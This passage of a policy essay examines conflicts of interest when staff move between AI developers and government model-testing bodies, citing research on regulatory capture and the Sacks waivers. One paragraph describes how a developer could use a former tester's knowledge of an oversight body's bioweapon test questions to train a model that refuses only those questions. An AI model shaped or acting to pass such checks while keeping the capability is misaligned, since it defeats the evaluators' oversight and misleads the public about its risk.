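Neither rule covers what Ana has promised not to say. Suppose she knows that a safeguard in the developer's models fails when users write in certain languages. Her confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling CAISSI, which hired her partly for that kind of knowledge. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected breach of the law, but a weak safeguard often breaks no law. Ana could still suggest that CAISSI test the models in several languages.

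A promise not to criticise the company can do more damage, especially if money depends on it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Those who signed could not disclose that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual.

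A government tester who had signed such an agreement and still held the equity would have had a lot to lose from a harsh public report on OpenAI. Section 208 would have required that tester to stay out of OpenAI's cases anyway. Selling the equity would have ended the conflict of interest and much of OpenAI's leverage over the tester.

### Former developer staff at the testing bodies

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and joined the US institute in April 2024, so the one-year rule no longer covered OpenAI when he arrived. The Commerce Department said his job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He knew from experience how developers shape a model's behaviour, and he had some professional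 stake in the method's reputation.

Christiano's link to Anthropic was more recent. He had been one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and according to Anthropic he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government post. The one-year rule covers former trustees, but he had served the trust rather than Anthropic itself, so it is debatable whether the rule applied to tests of Anthropic's models.

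In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing unnamed sources, reported that some NIST staff opposed his appointment because of his association with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. The ethics regulation did not support their objection, because a note at the end states that political, religious or moral views are no reason to keep an employee off a case. That rule seems right for a government agency, but it means recusal cannot deal with assumptions a recruit brings from a company.

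Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer reported that the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. There is no public evidence that he went easy on OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer background can also count against a recruit. It apparently did for Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed after four days as head of CAISI.

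UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from universities and safety organisations, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg column carried by Mint. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, but in private they voice worries about new AI systems, and many want governments to intervene more. This counts only a little against the idea that former company staff arrive favouring weak regulation, because the leaders of the AI companies also say they want government rules.

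### Staff on loan through the Tech Force

The US Tech Force lets some company staff work in government without resigning. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025, mainly to recruit early-career engineers for two-year terms. About 500 had started work by November 2026, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

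Tech Force also borrows managers from companies such as OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. They take unpaid leave for one or two years and draw a government salary, but remain employees of their company. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the programme, was recruiting more than 100 of them in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported that the first was not due to start until around the beginning of June. Companies nominate the managers and have also agreed to help Tech Force alumni find private-sector jobs.

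These managers can keep the unvested stock that Ana had to give up. Section 209 of the criminal code forbids outside pay for government work, but the Justice Department concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that stock awarded earlier can generally keep vesting, because the company granted it for work at the company. The opinion's hypothetical employee receives an award that vests in equal quarterly instalments over three years, then spends 12 months in government. A third of the award would vest in that time. If the award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 in stock during the year, more than the salary of either research post in CAISSI's budget request.

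The stock vests only while the person still works for the company. A borrowed manager who angered the company enough to be fired would probably lose any unvested stock.

The Justice Department based its conclusion on assumptions that OPM supplied. These were that the managers would stay out of any matter affecting their company, work on separate technology projects and hold no policymaking positions, and that the company would be large and publicly traded. The opinion does not address stock from start-ups. The department also advises companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary stock awards, so that an award cannot be a reward for joining the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has promised that the agency will not put former company staff in a position to make purchasing decisions.

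Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, doubted that recusal would be enough. People who hold AI stock would be advising the government on AI, which he said would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the programme wants has substantial deferred stock, and that asking them to forfeit it would be unworkable. Both points seem right, but how much they matter depends on the job. For example, someone on loan from OpenAI can fix a benefits website without affecting OpenAI much.

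CAISI would be a much worse place for a manager on loan from an AI company, though FedScoop's reports don't mention anyone from the Tech Force working there. Under section 208, a current employer's financial interests count as the official's own. A manager on leave from OpenAI would have to stay out of every test of an OpenAI model, and probably some general guidance too. The manager could still test foreign models and those of OpenAI's American rivals, but Anthropic or Google might reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to someone who was going back to OpenAI the following year.

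### A former Meta lobbyist at the Irish regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces EU privacy law against the many large technology companies that have their European base in the country. It has been investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot, over fake intimate images. In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as the Commission's third commissioner. Sweeney had lobbied in Ireland for Facebook and then for WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, and had later worked for the payments company Stripe and a London lobbying firm. All the earlier commissioners had come from the public sector, according to RTÉ's *European Commission has 'no powers' to intervene in Sweeney appointment*.

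In October 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about how Ireland had appointed a former tech lobbyist to its Data Protection Commission. It argued that the process lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest, and that EU law requires data protection regulators to be above any suspicion of partiality. The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported that the interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for big technology interests, and that another candidate had also complained about the lawyer's involvement.

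The European Commission replied that it had no power to act on such appointments. Johnny Ryan of the Council disagreed, citing earlier EU action against Belgium and Poland. In November the Council said that the Commission had asked Ireland for more information, but it later accepted that it had misread a letter about a different complaint, according to RTÉ.

The Irish justice department said it was fully satisfied with the selection process. The Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases* reports that Des Hogan, a fellow commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the selection was independent and that nobody in Ireland would apply for such jobs otherwise. *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026) reports Sweeney's account that the three commissioners agreed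 on her first day that she would take no part in decisions about Meta or Stripe, or in related matters from her time there. She had worked on Meta matters from 2015 to 2021 and on Stripe matters in 2021 and 2022.

Sweeney's recusal goes further than the American one-year rule, which would have stopped covering Meta in 2022. But the commissioners set their own terms, and Sweeney's wording leaves some doubt about whether she will stay out of a case about Meta's conduct in 2026. Another drawback is that the recusal removes her from cases about the company she knows best.

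The complaint was made about two weeks after Sweeney took office, so it could not be based on anything she had done in the role. It raises a fair question about how she was selected and about public trust, but it is not evidence that Meta has influenced a decision.

### The case for hiring from the companies

An oversight body that refused to hire from developers would have few other places to recruit. Universities and independent testing groups have some of the skills it needs, but few people outside the companies have experience building the largest models. Sweeney makes a similar argument about regulators in general and wants more people with industry backgrounds to join them.

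A large pay cut is also some evidence of a recruit's motives. Ana gave up $1 million in stock and a much higher salary, which would be an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to help her old company, though she may expect to return at a higher rank. The Tech Force's managers give up much less money when they leave their companies, so it can attract more people, but their decision to join is weaker evidence of their motives.

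Former insiders may also be stricter because they know where to look. In the earlier invented case, a developer handed over only seven of its ten tests for biological risk. An outsider could easily miss the gap, but someone who had worked on the developer's testing team might notice it at once and could ask for the other three tests without revealing the results.

Former employees don't always feel loyal to the company they left. Sinéad McSweeney, Ireland's next online safety commissioner, used to be an executive at Twitter and settled a court case against the company in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Former Twitter executive to become State’s next online safety commissioner* (2026). A grievance could also bias regulators against their former employer.

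UK AISI offers some support for the claim about skill, since it has many former developer staff and developers have publicly credited it with finding faults. But it also has far more money and people than CAISSI, so its success can't be attributed to its recruits' backgrounds alone. Whether former insiders are stricter remains uncertain. An oversight body could test this fairly easily by giving the same model to two teams, only one of which includes the developer's former staff, and comparing their findings before either team speaks to the company.

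## Officials who leave to work for AI companies

A government tester on a two-year tour of duty knows from the start that they will need another job, and the companies that build the models are among the most likely employers. That prospect can affect the tester's decisions long before anyone makes an offer. Patent examiners and credit analysts have gone easier on the firms that later hired them, but securities lawyers who left for specialist law firms had been tougher than their colleagues. AI testing resembles all of these jobs in some ways. The clearest case of such a move from an AI oversight body is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, who now works at Anthropic.

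### How a future job can affect a decision today

Suppose that Ana, who left a developer to test models at CAISSI, wants to go back to industry. Over the next few years a job at the developer would pay her $3 million more than the government would. She finds a fault in its new model and believes that playing the fault down would raise her chance of an offer from 60% to 65%. Her expected gain from leniency is

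Δp × V

where Δp is the change in her chance of an offer and V is the extra pay. Five percentage points of $3 million is $150,000, or roughly a year's salary in one of CAISSI's research posts.

The favour costs the company very little. If Ana is as good as the other candidates, the company pays her only what it would have paid one of them for the same work. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, much of what a firm spends on an official doesn't benefit the official.

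A large pay gap doesn't create a temptation by itself. If several developers would hire Ana whatever she writes, Δp is close to zero and so is her gain. People who can test frontier models are scarce enough that this may be the usual situation. An 8% risk of discovery would also cancel the gain if no developer would hire her afterwards, because 92% of 65% is just under 60%.

Δp can also be negative, meaning that leniency lowers an official's chance of a job offer. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che in which officials can use their time in office to build either technical expertise or connections. If employers pay for expertise, the best preparation for the next job is to do the present one thoroughly. Suppose a rigorous report would raise Ana's chance of an offer from 60%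 to 70%, while a soft one would leave it at 60%. With the same $3 million pay gap as before, leniency would cost her 10% of that gap, or $300,000, in expected pay, so she would have a financial reason to be rigorous.

Employers can reward rigour only if they can see it. When a developer publicly credits UK AISI with finding a vulnerability, other developers learn that its testers are good. CAISSI's testers have had no similar way to show their skill since the ban on publishing their assessments. The company that Ana tested may know how thorough she was, but its rivals probably don't, and that company is the one employer with a reason to resent her report. The ban therefore probably weakens the career reward for rigour more than the reward for leniency.

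### Skill, contacts and inside knowledge

A company that hires former officials may want their skill, their contacts or their knowledge of what the government is planning. Skill is the least troubling of these. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. A former intelligence officer who is good at catching spies is useful to a company even without contacts in government.

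Contacts are harder to separate from skill, because someone who has spent ten years in government usually has both. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated them by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24%, and the drop lasted for years. Their knowledge of tax law and Senate procedure had not changed, so the drop measures the value of the connection. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* gives the average loss as $177,000, with larger losses for lobbyists whose contacts had sat on the committees that control taxes and spending.

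These figures cover lobbyists whose connections to Congress came from past jobs. They show that clients pay for access, but not that anyone made a lenient decision to become a lobbyist later. Contacts can also lose their value quickly. The Information reported that Anthropic had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staffers. Anthropic considered a Republican for a senior government relations job, then promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

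Inside knowledge may matter more in AI testing than in most kinds of regulation. A tester at an oversight body may know which questions the body uses to check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that hired the tester could train its next model to refuse those questions while leaving it willing to answer similar ones. The tester may also have examined a rival's unreleased model. Even if a confidentiality agreement stops the tester from taking documents, they will still remember which approaches worked. If developers expect testers to take such knowledge to competitors, they will probably share less with the body.

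### Leniency at the patent office and in credit ratings

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms, mostly law firms, that filed them. They then checked which firms later hired the examiners. Overall, 63% of applications succeeded. When the firm later hired the examiner, the success rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%, depending on the statistical controls.

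Examiners may have ended up at firms that filed better applications, which could also explain the result, but the office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't simply pick the easy ones. The result also held when Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for some examiners being generally lenient and some firms being generally successful.

Examiners may still have approved a particular firm's applications and wanted to work there because they admired it. Three further results make this less likely. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postcode, which might have hired them but never did. Those firms' success rates were 6.2% to 11% higher. Leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and smaller in recessions. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities,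 where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office were not.

The extra patents also appear to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. The study comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than a list of job moves could, because it shows that decisions changed and that the public probably lost something. It doesn't show that the law firms intended this. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal.

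They also caution against concluding that the office should restrict where examiners work after they leave. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people and make them work harder, and the study can't show whether those benefits outweigh the leniency.

Analysts at credit rating agencies, which are private companies, face a similar temptation because they often leave to work for the firms they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings of analysts who made this move with those of benchmark agencies, and looked at how the difference changed before the analysts switched jobs. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other firms they covered. The effect was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation by Tabakovic and Wollmann's estimate.

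Kempf, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied analysts at Moody's who rated securitised debt, which is debt backed by pools of loans. Those who left for investment banks had been more accurate on average than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. But they were no more accurate than their colleagues on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. According to ProMarket, their performance on those securities got worse in their last year at Moody's.

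### Tougher lawyers and busier bank regulators

Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, suggests the opposite. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. In cases involving damages, these lawyers had won larger sums than the others. They were no more or less likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or charge the chief executive.

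The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages than cases handled by those who joined a typical firm. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. The specialised firms seem to have hired the lawyers who had given them the most trouble, rather than lenient ones.

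However, lawyers who joined specialist firms were weaker on some measures if they had worked near senior SEC officials in Washington or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are probably most useful in those circumstances.

A smaller part of the study covers lawyers who moved in the opposite direction, from private law firms to the SEC. They got about the same results as their colleagues. If that holds in AI, former company staff who join a regulator would be neither more lenient than their colleagues, as critics fear, nor stricter, as supporters hope.

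The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have let an investigation lapse before that point, and the SEC does not publish data that would reveal this. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court, according to the New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Over five years, former staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent companies before the agency, some within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

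Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Banks in trouble with their regulators may simply need people who understand the rules.

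That explanation suggests that a future job could also distort regulation by giving regulators who expect to sell their knowledge a reason to favour complicated rules, because simple ones would leave them with little to sell. A tester could likewise design an evaluation so intricate that developers have to hire former testers to understand it. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether regulators favoured complicated rules for this reason, or whether an individual regulator favoured a particular bank.

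*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day the hire was announced. Investors might have expected favours or better management. In the following quarter, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms reduced their debt relative to their size. The study found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire.

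Former regulators from agencies that did not oversee the firm brought no such change, so general competence can't be the whole explanation. Knowing what its own regulator worries about, or whom to ask, could help a firm reduce risk. Shive and Forster, who could see only public enforcement, conclude that any exchange of favours was at least not flagrant.

Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo examined 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies and found that 495 had worked in government before taking their current jobs. Of those, 128 had stayed in the same sector, and more than a third had waited less than two years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). They argue that rules should vary with the agency and the job. Their count does not cover what the former officials did in office to get those jobs.

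### Which of these jobs AI testing resembles

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann, like Cornaggia and colleagues, matched officials' decisions to the firms that later hired them and found leniency towards those firms. The SEC and banking studies mainly measured how tough officials were in general. Kempf's analysts fit both findings, since they did better work than their colleagues overall but not on their future employers' securities. It seems quite possible for the same person to build a reputation for rigour while being lenient towards one company.

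That kind of exception could apply to AI testers. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a tester will often examine a model from a company they might want to work for. Patent examiners typically left government jobs paying between $75,000 and $104,000 for private ones with starting salaries of up to about $160,000. In AI, the difference can be millions of dollars. Testers' work is also hard to check. Junior patent examiners had similar latitude, since their supervisors tended to approve their decisions without looking closely.

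But a patent examiner decides many routine applications alone, and an unjustified approval attracts little attention. A team usually tests a frontier model, perhaps alongside another government's team, and thousands of outsiders start probing the model the day it is released. A tester who hid a serious fault would risk embarrassment within weeks. That risk is lower for dangerous abilities that few outsiders have the expertise or permission to investigate, such as help with biological weapons.

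The SEC study is the better guide to what developers look for in a recruit, because developers also need people who can find faults. It also suggests where any leniency would be hardest to see. A tester is unlikely to falsify a result, but might leave out a test that could go badly or accept the company's explanation a day sooner than usual, and neither would show up in a published report.

The patent office's figure of 12.6% to 17.6% shouldn't be applied to AI, because pay, secrecy and the number of employers are too different, and no comparable study of AI testers exists. But the evidence supports paying much more attention to testers who are examining a company they might soon join than to the fact that many testers will eventually work in industry.

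### Who has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly ran the US institute for its first year and oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

Kelly's move deserves scrutiny because her institute dealt directly with Anthropic, which later hired her. Nothing public suggests that she favoured the company. Its agreement with the institute gave the government access to its models, and OpenAI made an agreement too. She also left about two weeks after a change of president, when officials commonly look for other work. It would be useful to compare how the institute treated the two companies while she was in charge, and outsiders could start with the test reports it published in late 2024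 on a model from each.

Most of the other well-known moves involve people who shaped policy or held political office but never tested a model for an oversight body. Dean Ball was the main author of President Trump's AI Action Plan while at the White House science office. He then went to a think tank and joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team that advises its leadership on frontier AI policy, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. A national AI plan affects a whole industry, so any favour to OpenAI in it would be hard to find.

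In some cases, the timing rules out a career incentive. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026 (Financial News, 2026). He left the White House in January 2021, when Anthropic was just being founded, so he can't have been seeking a seat on its board while in office. His experience and contacts could still be useful to a company that was on bad terms with the second Trump administration. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* describes a public quarrel a few months earlier between the company and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI.

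George Osborne, now at OpenAI, stopped being Britain's chancellor in 2016, when the company was less than a year old. Rishi Sunak is a more relevant example. As prime minister he announced UK AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. He left office in July 2024 and now advises Anthropic. It seems unlikely that he set up an institute to examine the company's products in order to please it, although Anthropic's leaders have long argued for this sort of testing.

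Similar doubts apply to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom Anthropic named its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. He had co-led a 2025 study that informed California's SB 53, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The law imposes duties on Anthropic, but the company also endorsed it.

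Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit from both parties, which makes sense for companies that want access whoever wins the next election. According to Anthropic's announcement, its national security advisory council includes Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI's new state policy staff include Jessica Schumer, who worked in the Obama administration and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House. Both had most recently worked at Amazon and Meta, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), so neither went straight from a public post to OpenAI.

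The largest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants to keep former officials who join AI companies out of the next Democratic administration. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 senior Biden officials who have joined the AI industry, with 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The former officials it names at those two companies came mainly from defence, homeland security, the National Security Council and the office that subsidises chip factories. A developer might want contracts, permits or advice on export controls from these bodies, but none of them tests models for safety.

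The group defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, consultants, lobby groups and investors. It doesn't compare the total with other industries, so the total can't show whether AI companies hired unusually many officials. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the tracker behind the count, acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some people out of jobs they had planned to keep.

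Departures can weaken a government even when no favours are exchanged. In June 2026 Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, was planning to leave while his office and the Treasury disagreed over how to respond to new AI models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, planned to leave the same month. Losing two or three good testers would weaken a body as small as CAISSI far more than a large ministry.

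### What former officials may still do

American law mostly lets former officials choose their new employer but restricts what they may do for it. The main statute, section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, about a specific case in which they took a personal and substantial part. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under their official responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department on any matter for one year, and a few of the highest-ranking may not lobby senior officials anywhere in the executive branch for two years.

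For most staff, pay determines who counts as senior, and the threshold is a little under $200,000. CAISSI's research posts pay less than that, so Ana could leave on a Friday, start at the developer on Monday and call her old colleagues that week about its next model, as long as testing that model counted as a new case. She could never represent the developer in a dispute over the test she had worked on. Kelly's pay may well have put her in the senior group, but the one-year restriction on senior staff would have ended for her in February 2026.

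Even senior officials can generally help a new employer behind the scenes. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and could not appear before the agency for clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise his new colleagues on how to deal with the SEC. Former senators can also advise behind the scenes during their two-year lobbying ban, according to The Nation's *Six Months After Leaving Office, Most US Senators Already Land Corporate Boards*. A former tester could similarly draft the developer's reply to CAISSI for someone else to send.

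Section 207 also has an exception for communications that only supply scientific or technological information, if the agency has approved a procedure for them. This is reasonable, since a former tester may be best able to explain a model's behaviour. In AI testing, though, a technical explanation often persuades testers to change a finding.

The ban on contacts makes a former official's connections less valuable to a company, at least for a while, but doesn't reduce the value of their skill. Companies then have more reason to hire for skill, which gives officials who are still in their posts more reason to be rigorous.

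Britain asks former ministers and senior civil servants to clear any new job they take within two years of leaving. Until October 2025 an advisory committee reviewed these jobs, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government then closed the committee and split its work between the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, who handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission, which handles the most senior officials. Departments decide on cases involving more junior staff, who would include most of UK AISI's researchers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now lose their severance pay.

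Approval usually requires people not to lobby the government for up to two years after leaving office. For Sunak that period ended in July 2026. He had told the old committee that he would give his pay from Anthropic to charity, which removes most of the financial motive, but the company still gets any benefit from his advice and contacts. Osborne needed no clearance because he had left government so long before.

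The European Union can go further and forbid former officials from taking a job. Under Article 16 of its Staff Regulations, officials must report any new occupation they plan to take up within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may refuse permission or attach conditions. It should also, in principle, bar senior officials from lobbying former colleagues for a year after they leave on matters they were responsible for.

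An AI Office evaluator who wanted to join a developer would need the Commission's agreement, even if the evaluator never planned to contact the Office again. But the Commission has only 30 working days to reply, and if it misses the deadline, the evaluator can take the job.

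## Advisers who keep their company ties

Rules on moving between government and industry do little about advisers who work in both at once. An adviser can spend part of the week helping a government decide how to treat AI companies and the rest working for one of them, or investing in dozens. The United States has a legal category for such people, while British officials work out terms for each case under a code of conduct. The American rules let David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advise President Trump on AI while he kept hundreds of technology investments. In Britain, Matt Clifford tried to combine a senior job at Anthropic with the chair of a public research agency, and resigned from the agency within a week.

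Advisers usually can't decide anything, but they often draft the options that officials choose from. Suppose a minister asks a part-time adviser how the government should test new AI models. The adviser writes a paper with three options, all voluntary for the companies, and the minister picks the strictest. The minister made the decision, but compulsory testing was never on the list. If the adviser owns shares in a developer, it is very hard to tell whether the shares explain the omission or the adviser honestly thought compulsory testing was a bad idea.

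### Special government employees

A special government employee is a temporary or part-time US official who may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period, or about half the working days in a year. The category lets the government use outside experts who keep their private jobs, and most of them have historically sat on advisory boards and committees, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Warren and Stansbury (2025), in *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, put the total at roughly 40,000, with around 97% on advisory committees. Some of the other 1,200 or so work much closer to decisions than committee members do.

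A company may pay special government employees for the days they work for the government, although the law forbids such pay for ordinary officials. But Section 208, the U.S. Code's rule on financial conflicts, explicitly covers special government employees too. Ana, the imagined government tester, would therefore need a waiver to keep her $3 million stake in a developer while testing its models, even if she worked only two days a week.

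The 130-day limit is the justification for the looser rules, but outsiders can't easily check whether advisers stay within it. A day counts if the government pays for it or if the employee does more than trivial work. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress asked Sacks in September 2025 how many days he had worked. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. His investment firm said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days when he did government work, but neither gave a public count.

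### What Sacks sold and kept

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and agreed to join the White House only if he could keep working at the firm, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He took no government pay. Fortune (2025) reported that he and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. Axios (2025), citing a White House memo, reported that he also began selling his stakes in companies that build the main AI models or run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta.

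Some of Sacks's crypto investments were hard to sell. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him a waiver that, as quoted by The Lever, covered "particular matters of general applicability" concerning that industry. Such matters affect a whole class of companies, as a bill or a rule does. On that wording, Sacks could help design rules for every crypto exchange, but the waiver didn't cover a government contract with an exchange he partly owned.

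The White House considered Sacks's remaining crypto stakes "not so substantial" as to affect his work because they came to less than 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). NOTUS's *The White House Gave an Anti-Fraud Leader a Conflict-of-Interest Waiver* reports that Warrington used the phrase again in 2026 to clear an anti-fraud official with an interest in Amazon. The phrase comes from section 208 itself, so the repetition proves little.

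A small share of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. The public filings don't say what Sacks's remaining stakes are worth, but if he had $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of those stakes by 10% would earn him $3.8 million. Ana's $3 million stake would probably fail the same test, because it is most of what she owns. Treating them differently makes some sense, since a gain that would change Ana's life might barely matter to a billionaire, but a bad rule does no less harm when the adviser is richer.

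Sacks also received a waiver for his AI interests, which are harder to define because almost any software company might use AI. The White House classed 11 of his remaining investments as AI interests. The New York Times counted 449, because it included 438 that the White House had classed as software or hardware companies but that promote AI products or services. Forty-one companies had AI in their names. The White House said that many of the software firms did not yet use AI materially in their core business, though many were likely to at some point. That is a weak reason to disregard them when the official advises on AI, since his policies will still be in effect when those firms adopt AI.

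The White House said Sacks had sold or started to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict. That figure and The New York Times' count of 449 stakes can both be right. The White House figure covers only companies it considered a possible conflict and probably measures the value of the holdings. The Times counted companies of every size under a broader definition, and most of the 449 stakes could be tiny.

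Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Any valid waiver is somewhat like an advance pardon, because it permits what section 208 would otherwise punish. Clark objected more specifically that nobody did a rigorous, objective analysis before granting such broad waivers.

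Sacks replied on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. That is plausible, but the filings omit the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't work out how much he gave up. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The law requires only that the White House consult that office, and Warrington noted in the crypto waiver that the final decision belonged to the White House. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before that waiver.

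### Whether the investments affected policy

Sacks worked to remove limits on exports of Nvidia's AI chips, according to The New York Times. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make up to $200 billion from the deal. In July he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the Oval Office for chip sales to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

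This is good evidence that Sacks helped change policy in a company's favour, but it doesn't show that his investments were the reason. The New York Times argues that the spread of Nvidia's chips expands the AI industry and so helps the companies Sacks holds stakes in. Anyone with money in AI would gain in the same indirect way, and many people with no such investments agree with him about exports. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirati deal and that he had consulted many people besides Huang. Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign sales was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

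The financial interest was much more direct in the case of the GENIUS Act, a law Sacks promoted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, which serves stablecoin issuers, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. After the bill passed, BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules perfectly. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. She may well be right, but a waiver for matters of general applicability permits this kind of gain, which a company shares with the rest of its industry.

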